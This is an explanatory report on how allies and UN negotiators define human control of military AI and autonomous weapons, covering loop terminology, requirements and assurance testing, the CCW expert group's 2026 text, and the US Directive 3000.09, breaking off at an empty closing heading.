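# Shared terminology for human control of military AI, and how disagreement over definitions affects assurance

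## Human control, assurance and the need for shared terms

Human control of military AI is people's ability to direct, limit or stop what an AI-enabled system does. An AI-enabled system is any system, weapon or not, in which AI performs some function. Examples include software that sorts satellite images, a program that recommends targets to a staff officer, and a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) favors the term "AI-enabled system" because a writer can use it without first settling how much autonomy the system has. An autonomous weapon system is, broadly, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once activated, though states dispute the exact definition. A decision-support system only informs or recommends, and a person formally makes the decision.

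Allied governments, militaries and engineers agree that people should control military AI systems, but they disagree on what to call this control, and even when they use the same phrase they often have different requirements in mind. This does little harm in a speech, but it matters when somebody has to buy a system, test it and sign a statement that people can control it. That statement should rest on assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. Nobody can gather that evidence until someone has stated the property. Disagreement over terms therefore causes some of the difficulty of assuring human control, but some would remain even if every ally adopted the same definitions.

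### In, on and out of the loop

Most people first encounter the subject through the idea of a loop, a repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. DiNapoli traces this language back to at least 1965, when M. J. Pedelty reviewed the field of artificial intelligence for NASA and divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the idea to weapons, using three categories. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does so while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

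This is easy to remember but hard to apply, because the answer depends on what one includes in the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it detects an obstacle ahead. If the loop is all of driving, including the decision to switch the cruise control on and off, the driver is in it. If the loop is only the management of speed and distance, the same driver merely monitors and is on it. The same problem arises in military cases. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot would be "calling plays", as Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, put it in 2022. That pilot could be described as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

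A worse fault is that the image of the loop sets no threshold for control, so placing a person in or on the loop doesn't establish whether they can affect the outcome. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without looking at the screen is still in the loop. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. Delegates at the United Nations now speak of nominal human control, in which a person has a role on paper but lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the outcome.

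DiNapoli also objects that focusing on the loop draws policymakers towards adding a person at the last moment and away from people's earlier decisions. For many weapons, people exercise most of their control through those earlier decisions.

### Control in real time and control set in advance

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) distinguishes real-time control from prior control. Its example of real-time control is the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together at a ground station, watch live video and steer the aircraft and its weapons, often in contact with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. The paper's example of prior control is the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition. A person enters the signature of a particular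 radar and launches the weapon, which then searches on its own for up to two hours and attacks if it finds a match, with no further human involvement.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl, lists conditions under which real-time supervision fails. An enemy or the weather may cut communications. A point-defence system may have to respond faster than a person can. There may be more machines than people to watch them, or more information than a person can take in. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that a force may need radio silence to stay hidden. In these cases, control set in advance may be the only kind available. Commanders can still limit the area, duration and permitted behaviour, and set conditions under which the system must abort.

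Prior control requires foresight. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a soldier who sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the village is as the soldier expected, the soldier made the moral decision and the drone carried it out. But if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, control may have lapsed even though the drone followed its instructions. The Harpy's limited flight time makes foresight easier, since its user has to predict only two hours ahead, and its makers did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities.

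Van Diggelen and colleagues think the Harpy can be under human control, but someone who looks only at what happens after launch would put the human out of the loop. Other definitions draw the boundary differently. Tsamados et al. (2024) define *operational* human control as the decisions and actions by which human operators keep AI systems effective, safe, ethical and lawful during deployment. Boardman and McNeish count measures across a system's whole life, including regulation, the choice of training data, the design of the interface and the training of crews. Both usages are reasonable, but an assurance team that adopts the wider one has to study the work of the procurement office as well as that of the operators.

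### From a policy phrase to a claim

Engineers have their own terms for specifying what a buyer needs and checking that a product provides it. In the definition used by Boardman and McNeish, a requirement identifies a characteristic or constraint of a product or process, and it must be unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. A product can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements were wrong. The buyer uses the result of an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence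 for it, so that a sceptical reader can see which evidence supports which part of the claim.

Suppose a ministry is buying a system to defend a base against drones, and its policy is that people must have appropriate control over the use of force. The ministry has to turn that phrase into a requirement. A NATO research group has drafted examples, including one that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project replaces the bracketed words with its own terms. This one might specify twenty seconds between the alert and the operator's last chance to cancel, in at least 95 of every 100 engagements.

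Testers can now measure the interval and how often operators cancel the engagements they ought to cancel. Trained crews use a simulator that presents a mixture of hostile drones, friendly drones and civilian aircraft, and the records from these trials are the evidence. The assurance case then ends with a modest and fairly clear claim that trained crews can stop a mistaken engagement in time, at the measured success rate, under the conditions of the trials.

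If the brackets stay empty, the chain breaks at the second link, but every later document still looks in order. The test team needs a number, so either it or the manufacturer picks one. One team settles on five seconds and another on twenty. Both systems pass, and both reports record that the system gives its operators sufficient time. A minister who reads the two reports side by side cannot tell that the same words describe very different amounts of control.

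NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists unverifiable terms to keep out of requirements, including "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient". Governments have chosen much the same adjectives for their policies on military AI. The checklist does allow a gap in a requirement if the writer enters a best estimate, marks it "to be resolved", and records why it is there, who must settle it and by what date. An undefined adjective provides no estimate, reason, responsible person or deadline.

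Another item on the checklist concerns sentences that begin "The operator shall". These almost always describe operations rather than product requirements, so they belong in another document. This matters for human control because a policy on it is mostly about what people do, while a product requirement can only cover what the system provides to them, such as time, information and a working means of stopping it. Whether the operator uses these well depends on training, staffing and orders, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

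Policy writers can have good reasons for leaving terms open. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026), the readout of a May 2026 webinar held by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records the argument that technical disciplines narrow each term to a single meaning so that they can measure it, while law, doctrine, ethics and diplomacy may leave room for interpretation by design. One policy has to cover both a minesweeper and a target-recommendation program, and no single number would suit both. *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (Prestes et al., 2025) argues for more precision. It blames loose definitions on the ambiguity of natural language, proposes using methods from computer science instead, and warns that describing a system too loosely or too tightly leads to missed opportunities or preventable risks. The two positions are compatible if someone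 with the authority to do so fixes the meaning of the terms for each system before testing begins, because vague policy wording does harm only when it reaches the test team unchanged.

Even a clearly defined requirement can be inadequate. Twenty seconds, for example, may be too short for a tired crew handling six alerts at four in the morning. That would be a failure of validation that only trials with real crews could reveal, even if everyone agreed on the terms.

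### Many phrases, and the difference between two kinds of confusion

Boardman and McNeish collected the wording used to describe human control of autonomous weapons and arranged it as a set of interchangeable parts. They describe the list as incomplete.

| Part of the phrase | Alternatives in use |
|---|---|
| Opening verb | maintaining, ensuring, exerting, preserving |
| Adjective | substantive, meaningful, appropriate, context appropriate, sufficient |
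| Noun, after "human" | participation, involvement, responsibility, supervision, validation, control, judgment, decision, agency |
| Negative form | avoiding or preventing nominal human control |

Five adjectives and nine nouns can be combined into forty-five phrases for human control, and the choice of verb adds further variation. The most widely used phrase, "meaningful human control", came out of arms-control campaigning and has no agreed definition. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have given particular attention to "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combines two of the nouns.

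The nouns are not synonyms in ordinary English. A person can exercise judgment when deciding to launch a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. A person can also be involved in a decision that someone else makes. But two phrases sometimes mean the same thing, so the number of phrases does not in itself measure disagreement. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, IHRC (2013), compared their own terms with those in the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Their "human-on-the-loop weapon" was the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", a difference that a glossary entry can resolve.

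The American directive's closest term to "human-out-of-the-loop weapon" was "autonomous weapon system", but the directive also applied that term to supervised weapons. Anyone who treated the two terms as equivalent would misjudge how many weapons a rule covered.

One word with two meanings is the more dangerous confusion, since nothing in the text alerts the reader to the difference. In the table above, "validation" presumably means that a person confirms what a machine proposes, but to a test engineer it means checking that the whole product suits its purpose. If a contractor reports that a targeting function includes validation, readers who understand the word in these two senses will picture quite different safeguards. Lawyers have a similar worry. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch security think tank, criticises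 uses of "commander" and "command responsibility" that diverge from international criminal law, where the doctrine concerns a superior's liability for the crimes of subordinates. The panellists at the UN webinar complained that parts of the AI community had repurposed even "safety" and "red teaming", which safety and security engineers already used in another sense.

The webinar readout also describes negotiations that end with the parties broadly agreeing on the wording but still disagreeing about what it requires. A glossary may not help in these cases, because the parties may have chosen vague wording deliberately. The difference between this and an honest misunderstanding matters for assurance, because engineers can clear up a misunderstanding quickly, but a disagreement over what the policy demands has to go back to people who can change it.

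### Why coalitions feel this most

Disagreement over terms arises even within a single defence department. *Summary of A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with the need for policymakers, engineers, programme managers and operators to share one set of terms. A senior official can settle a dispute over definitions within one department, but nobody can do so for a coalition. One panellist at the UN webinar gave the US standard of "appropriate human judgment" as an example of a definition that allies and multilateral institutions may not share.

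The need for shared terms is most straightforward in joint procurement. Two governments that order the same system need one requirement, so they have to turn the adjectives their national policies use for human control into a single agreed number or test. If officials can't agree, they can write both adjectives into the contract, but the manufacturer would then decide what they mean and, in doing so, set limits on the use of force.

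Accepting a partner's test results is harder. Under NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a project should consider relying on an earlier project's product tests only if the documents meet its own standards and show that the earlier team tested against equivalent requirements, including environments. NASA wrote this rule for spacecraft parts, but the same reasoning applies to allies. A country that receives a report headed "appropriate levels of human judgment: verified" can't tell whether its own test for human involvement would have been stricter or laxer, or would have measured something else. It can repeat the trials, which would take time and money, or it can trust the result. Common terms would let it compare the tests, but they might still not be equivalent. For example, trials in a desert with rested crews are weak evidence about human control on a crowded coast.

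Governments also restrict how their forces may be used, and soldiers call these restrictions caveats. A government may lend its forces to an operation on condition that a human approves every target. To plan around that condition, the coalition commander needs to know whether approving a list of targets in the morning satisfies it, or whether someone must look at each target just before the strike. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's centre for command and control (NATO C2COE), makes the general point that commanders need a common standard for describing what the human does and what the machine does, because nations will implement AI differently and their systems may deploy side by side in one operation.

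National assurance works worst for chains of systems that pass data across borders. For example, one country's sensor might label a vehicle as a missile launcher, a second country's software might rank it near the top of a target list, and an officer from a third country might approve the strike. Each country can truthfully report that a person oversees its own part. But the officer sees a ranked list, and may not know how doubtful the sensor's label was or what the first country meant by marking it "confirmed". Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system individually and still lose control of the system of systems. NATO is aiming for such chains. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that the alliance's competitive edge will come from integrating AI across its shared digital backbone.

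Coalition politics also affects which terms a country uses, and a country may avoid a phrase without rejecting the idea behind it. A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, declines to recommend "meaningful human control" as a stand-alone standard for Australia and instead proposes procedures with the same intent but a different form, so that Australian forces can work with their American and British partners under the AUKUS pact.

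### Five questions to put to any definition

The phrases are a poor guide to how the definitions differ, so it helps to compare the definitions by their answers to the same questions: who controls, what they control, when, for what purpose, and how much. Van Diggelen and colleagues use three of these questions, sorting forms of control by what people control, when they control it and who does so. NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) has the same three as headings. Van Diggelen belonged to the research group behind that report, so it is not independent support for choosing these questions, but they do separate cases that the loop image does not distinguish.

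Control may rest with one operator, a team such as a Reaper drone's crew, or a long line of people that includes designers and commanders. They may control a machine's individual actions or only the goal it pursues. A person who gives a munition a precise radar signature has specified far more than one who gives a drone a photograph of a face and leaves the rest to its software. They may exercise control at any time from the moment the machine acts to months or years beforehand.

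The purpose of human control is easy to overlook. Boardman and McNeish report a distinction between meaningful human control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, and effective human control, which serves performance. A single design can serve both, but each requires different evidence. If crews with an override shoot down more incoming missiles than crews without one, that is evidence of effective control, but it does not show whether anyone could have recognised a civilian airliner and held fire.

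Definitions of human control usually leave out how much control is required. The NATO groups treat control as a matter of degree along six dimensions, including time, understanding and the ability to change what the system does, so a pass-or-fail test needs a threshold. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that meaningful human control is a useful concept only when its users define it by specific, measurable criteria. Yet their own conditions for it require that people have "sufficient" cognitive resources and that the machine be "sufficiently" predictable.

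## International talks: agreed words and disputed meanings

Governments have argued over these words mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block wording it opposes, and the group has adopted only those phrases on human control that no government was willing to block.

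### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law oblige states to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control".

The words "individual attacks" were soon dropped. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three things people might then mean: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and engaging targets), or over individual attacks. The choice affects what a tester would look for. Someone who launches a Harpy, the Israeli anti-radar munition, has little control over the weapon once it is flying. They may still have a good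 deal of control over the attack if they know that every radar in the area of the type it targets belongs to the enemy.

In a briefing paper quoted in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Article 36 accepted "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful" that expressed the same or a similar idea. Several governments were warier of the phrase "meaningful human control". Supporters of a ban had coined it, as the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) points out, so adopting it could look like a step towards a ban. In a 2018 working paper, the United States preferred to ask whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Even in 2026, when the proposed wording was milder, Israel objected that it suggested a person supervising the weapon throughout its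 operation, and Australia objected that human control is a means of obeying existing law, not a separate obligation.

In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states' positions changed. The July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated as another name for meaningful human control. By November, "control" had replaced "involvement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In May 2025 the chair put judgement first, making the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A Belgian delegate later reminded other delegates that this wording was already a concession by states that had wanted "meaningful".

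The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, kept the phrase and listed measures for putting it into practice. States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission, and it should either disable itself or have a way for users to deactivate it in time.

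These measures are much closer to engineering requirements than the phrase they explain. A test team could check whether a weapon stays inside its area or how long a crew needs to deactivate it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later pointed out to delegates that the measures set no precise limit on area or time. But a ministry writing a requirement would at least know which limits it had to specify.

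The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The July draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment" in the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other changes, which it blames on Russia, the United States and others. These changes removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the July draft's requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

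For anyone assuring a weapon, the loss of those four properties probably matters more than the order of the words. The ICRC had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, read all four as a threshold for handing a task to a machine, requiring that the operator be able to anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. Engineers know how to gather evidence on most of that, but they have no established test for "control and human judgment".

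Accounts of the adopted text already differ. Human Rights Watch objects that the text narrows the applicable law to international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on the conduct of war. The chair told a later meeting that control and human judgment support compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had suggested for a neighbouring paragraph. Australia thought that phrase would also cover the law of state responsibility.

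### The argument over where to put "human"

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records delegates spending most of an afternoon on whether to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment" or only before "judgment". In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had treated the substance as more important than the specific term. By September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) strongly recommended using "human" before both words.

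The British delegate supported the new word order because armed forces control their weapons through rules, procedures and limits built into the equipment, as well as through a person acting on the system. On this view, only the judgment has to be human. Israel wanted to separate the two nouns because "human judgment and control", read as one concept, could suggest continuous supervision. It pointed out that people also exercise judgment when they design a system, set its parameters or plan a mission.

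Pakistan replied that "control" on its own could be read to mean a machine controlling itself. That reading was plausible, because Finland's delegate, who did not share the worry, spoke of an autonomous weapon's onboard "self-control". The delegate observed that every weapon reaches a point after which its operators can't call off the attack, but that this "self-control" still could. Norway feared that the new word order would obscure the practical need for people to be able to apply their judgment to the weapon, so that it keeps doing what its commanders intended.

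Allied governments disagreed about the change. Britain, Australia and Japan supported it. Norway, Canada, Belgium, Bulgaria and Greece, all members of NATO like Britain, preferred the old order or accepted the new one only with safeguards. China sided with them on the order because it considered human control the core of the provision. But China and Norway had nearly opposite ideas of what the phrase they both favoured should require. China wanted to delete duration and geographical scope from the list of limits on a weapon's operation, whereas Norway wanted to put the number of engagements back in.

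Delegates also disagreed about when people must exercise control. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant control. If the law requires a fresh judgment at some point, someone must be able to act on it then.

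Sari's analysis of the Harpy shows why this is hard to settle. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signatures and set how close a match must be. But only the weapon can establish, after launch, that a particular emitter is one of those radars. Sari concludes that an operator can't complete the legal duty to verify a target at the moment of launch. The ICRC holds that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, so it wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari objects that if people must make every legal determination before launch, no weapon that picks its own targets could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't draw. The limits may be the stronger part of the ICRC's case, because a user who sends a Harpy over a stretch of sea for twenty minutes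 has far less to foresee than one who sends it over a coastline for two hours.

Participants also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory, which directly affects testing. The ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum, with details that vary from case to case. Canada, Israel and Australia regarded them as options to use where circumstances call for them. The American delegate considered some measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm. But he said that deactivating the weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible. He also objected to "in a timely manner", since IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. Testers can fail a weapon for lacking a compulsory measure, but they would struggle to do so if the measure were optional, because the manufacturer could always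 answer that it was not appropriate in this case.

### Which weapons the words apply to

A rule on human control also needs a definition of the weapons it governs, and the parties disagree more widely about that definition than about control. The right-hand column applies each definition to a Harpy sent to search an area for any radar on its list.

| Party | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the Harpy covered? |
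|---|---|---|
| ICRC | It selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Yes |
| United States | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| China (2018) | It is lethal, free of human intervention throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | No |
| Human Rights Watch (2016) | It selects and engages targets without meaningful human control | Depends on whether the decision to launch counts as such control |
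| UN experts (2026) | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention by a person | Yes |

China set out its five characteristics in a position paper to the group. A weapon must have all five to meet the definition, and the Harpy lacks at least two because it attacks only radars that match its library and doesn't learn. Few armies would want a weapon that had all five, so a government that defines autonomous weapons this way can support a ban on them and give up very little.

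Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by contrast, makes the absence of meaningful human control part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a weapon under such control doesn't count as one. That suits a campaign to ban whatever falls inside the definition, but a test team needs to identify an autonomous weapon first and then assess the control over it.

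The American definition depends on how people use the weapon. If an operator selects a particular tank and fires a missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find tanks for itself, it is an autonomous weapon. The UN experts tried to avoid a definition that depends on use. According to a UN transcript, the chair said on the last day of the talks that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

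He then had to explain an exception for weapons that people direct at a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The exception covers a formation of vehicles that the attackers have identified themselves, but not a class of vehicles from which the weapon chooses for itself. Bangladesh had asked for "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person must have determined each one, and Ireland had supported a Brazilian amendment on time and place, according to the United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting. They worried that an operator's knowledge of a target goes out of date. For example, an officer might identify a column of trucks at noon, and the munition might find it at four, after two ambulances have joined it. The weapon may have been outside the definition at noon, but it is hard to say whether it still is at four.

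Delegates also disagreed over individual words. The chair dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December. Because the definition then joined "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and", a state might argue that it doesn't cover a weapon if a person nominally performs one of those functions. Sari would close that loophole by defining the weapons by selection and engagement alone and treating identification as part of selection. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force", and a later United Nations transcript records Israel welcoming a draft that did so. Read strictly, those words could have excluded the Harpy, which attacks equipment, though the December text had provided that destroying objects without loss of life does not exempt a weapon.

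The definition of lethal autonomous weapons affects whether many are considered to exist already. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them as working "without manual human control" and reports that they are not yet in widespread development. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story on the text's adoption by 128 countries, reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them.

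### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's review conference, which met from 16 to 21 November. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which is a majority of its parties but not enough under the consensus rule.

Delegates set out their main positions in September at a preparatory meeting for the conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted the late deletions but considered the report a solid basis for a treaty, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, and added that states should decide for themselves what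 form that control takes. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United States had already argued alongside Russia that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March.

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The conference instead adopted a two-year mandate for experts to draw up international rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

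Whether the rules will be legally binding is undecided, and the answer will affect how governments read the technical wording. If the rules are binding, ministries will need evidence that each weapon complies, and their lawyers will want to know exactly what counts as control. If the rules are guidance, governments can more easily treat the measures as examples. Delegations therefore have a reason to argue over "must" and "can" before they know whether the text will be binding.

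### Two accounts of the Shenzhen summit

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific about military matters, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

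The Chinese wording covers all AI and calls for human control, while Bessent's covers only military decisions and calls for human involvement. Involvement is a weaker requirement, since an officer who receives a list of targets and may comment on it counts as involved. Both use the word "always", which could mean that somebody supervises the system at every moment or that somebody takes part at some stage of every operation. The second reading probably fits China's position better, because in Geneva two months earlier it had supported stating that human control need not be constant.

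Neither version includes a test for human control, and because the agreement was oral, outsiders have no text to interpret. If an American or Chinese commander uses a system that picks its own targets after launch, that commander's government can say a human was involved because a human launched it. The summit may still have value as a political signal, but it gives an ally's procurement office no criteria for assessing a system.

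### What vague wording buys, and who pays for it

Türkiye, Austria and Russia all agreed to the experts' report without having to abandon their positions. Hours before the experts adopted it, Türkiye's delegate said her government would join the consensus and asked the chair to record how it understood the text. She said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The following week, Austria called for a binding treaty based on the same text. Russia welcomed the report but repeated that states should choose their own methods of control.

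There is a fairly good diplomatic case for vague wording. A more precise text would probably have lost the support of one of these governments, and the consensus rule would then have blocked any text. The states did agree on a description of the weapons and accepted that lawful use depends on human judgment. Ukraine's delegate said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided that states choose it "with our eyes open". Sari went further in his piece for the Lieber Institute, arguing that a shallow definition would be worse than none because states would build their own rules on it.

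Without an agreed definition, somebody still has to decide what the words mean. Sari expects individual states to do this, and Austria fears that the result will be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Ukraine was concerned that some governments would use the lack of a definition to justify what the law forbids.

Friendly governments would also run into trouble. Suppose Britain and Norway jointly buy a loitering munition and copy "control and human judgment" into the contract. British officials, reasoning as their delegate did in Geneva, might accept a time limit and a geographical boundary in the software as control, and decisions made during mission planning as human judgment. Norwegian officials might want an operator to be able to act on a new judgment if circumstances change, and so ask for a data link and an abort command. These would add cost, and a force that needs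 radio silence could not use them. The contract team would have to meet a delivery date without the authority to settle a disagreement that diplomats had postponed.

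## The United States and the United Kingdom: two allied policies with different terms

That contract team would probably look for help in its governments' policies, and the United States and Britain both have detailed ones. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which the government describes as its way of achieving meaningful human control. Neither government has fixed how much judgment or involvement is enough. The policies differ most in what triggers extra scrutiny. In the United States, it depends on whether a weapon selects its own targets, and in Britain, on whether a system contains AI and how serious its risks are.

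### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the American policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest version that appears to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is still numbered Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 but found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

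The central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding" but not this phrase. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, pointed out that the 2023 revision again left it undefined.

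The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage its own targets once activated, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same hardware can therefore satisfy both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to engage each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. New orders or new software could move the drone from one category to the other. The directive makes commanders responsible for preventing such a change unless they have the necessary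 approval.

Like the definition discussed in Geneva, the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class of targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one. If that still counts as attacking the group the operator selected, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Otherwise, three of the department's most senior officials should have reviewed the swarm before anyone built it.

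### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. These trials, along with training and doctrine, must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI on new data. They must also repeat tests if later changes to the system might have weakened its safety features. The interface must show clearly which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine, and how to switch functions on and off.

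Testers could check most of this once someone supplied the numbers. However, the directive's section on testing covers whether the weapon works as expected and does not mention operators. Evidence about human judgment is considered mainly in the senior review.

Three officials conduct that review before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify that the design includes what people need to exercise appropriate judgment. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers verify that developers have demonstrated, with the real interface, doctrine and training, that the system gives people what they need to exercise that judgment.

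Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they select only materiel, such as incoming missiles, as targets. Two smaller exemptions cover some non-lethal weapons and similar defences for uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rule on human judgment, but their developers don't have to convince the three officials that they do.

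### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States put the commander's intentions first in its Geneva argument, and "judgment" suits that approach better than "control". An operator may have complete control over a weapon and exercise almost no judgment, for instance by approving every target the system recommends. The person who fires a homing missile gives up control of it, yet it may hit the intended vehicle more reliably than a missile steered by hand. A rule that simply required more control could therefore lead to worse decisions or less accurate fire.

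The American standard also does not imply that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

This is a reasonable argument for the word, but using it makes the tester's job harder. A tester can time an abort command, but the system's log doesn't show whether an operator thought before approving a recommendation. To find out, the tester has to plant mistaken recommendations in a trial and count how many the operators reject. The directive doesn't require such a trial, although a senior reviewer who took the word "demonstrated" seriously might ask for one.

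### The order to revise the directive in 2026

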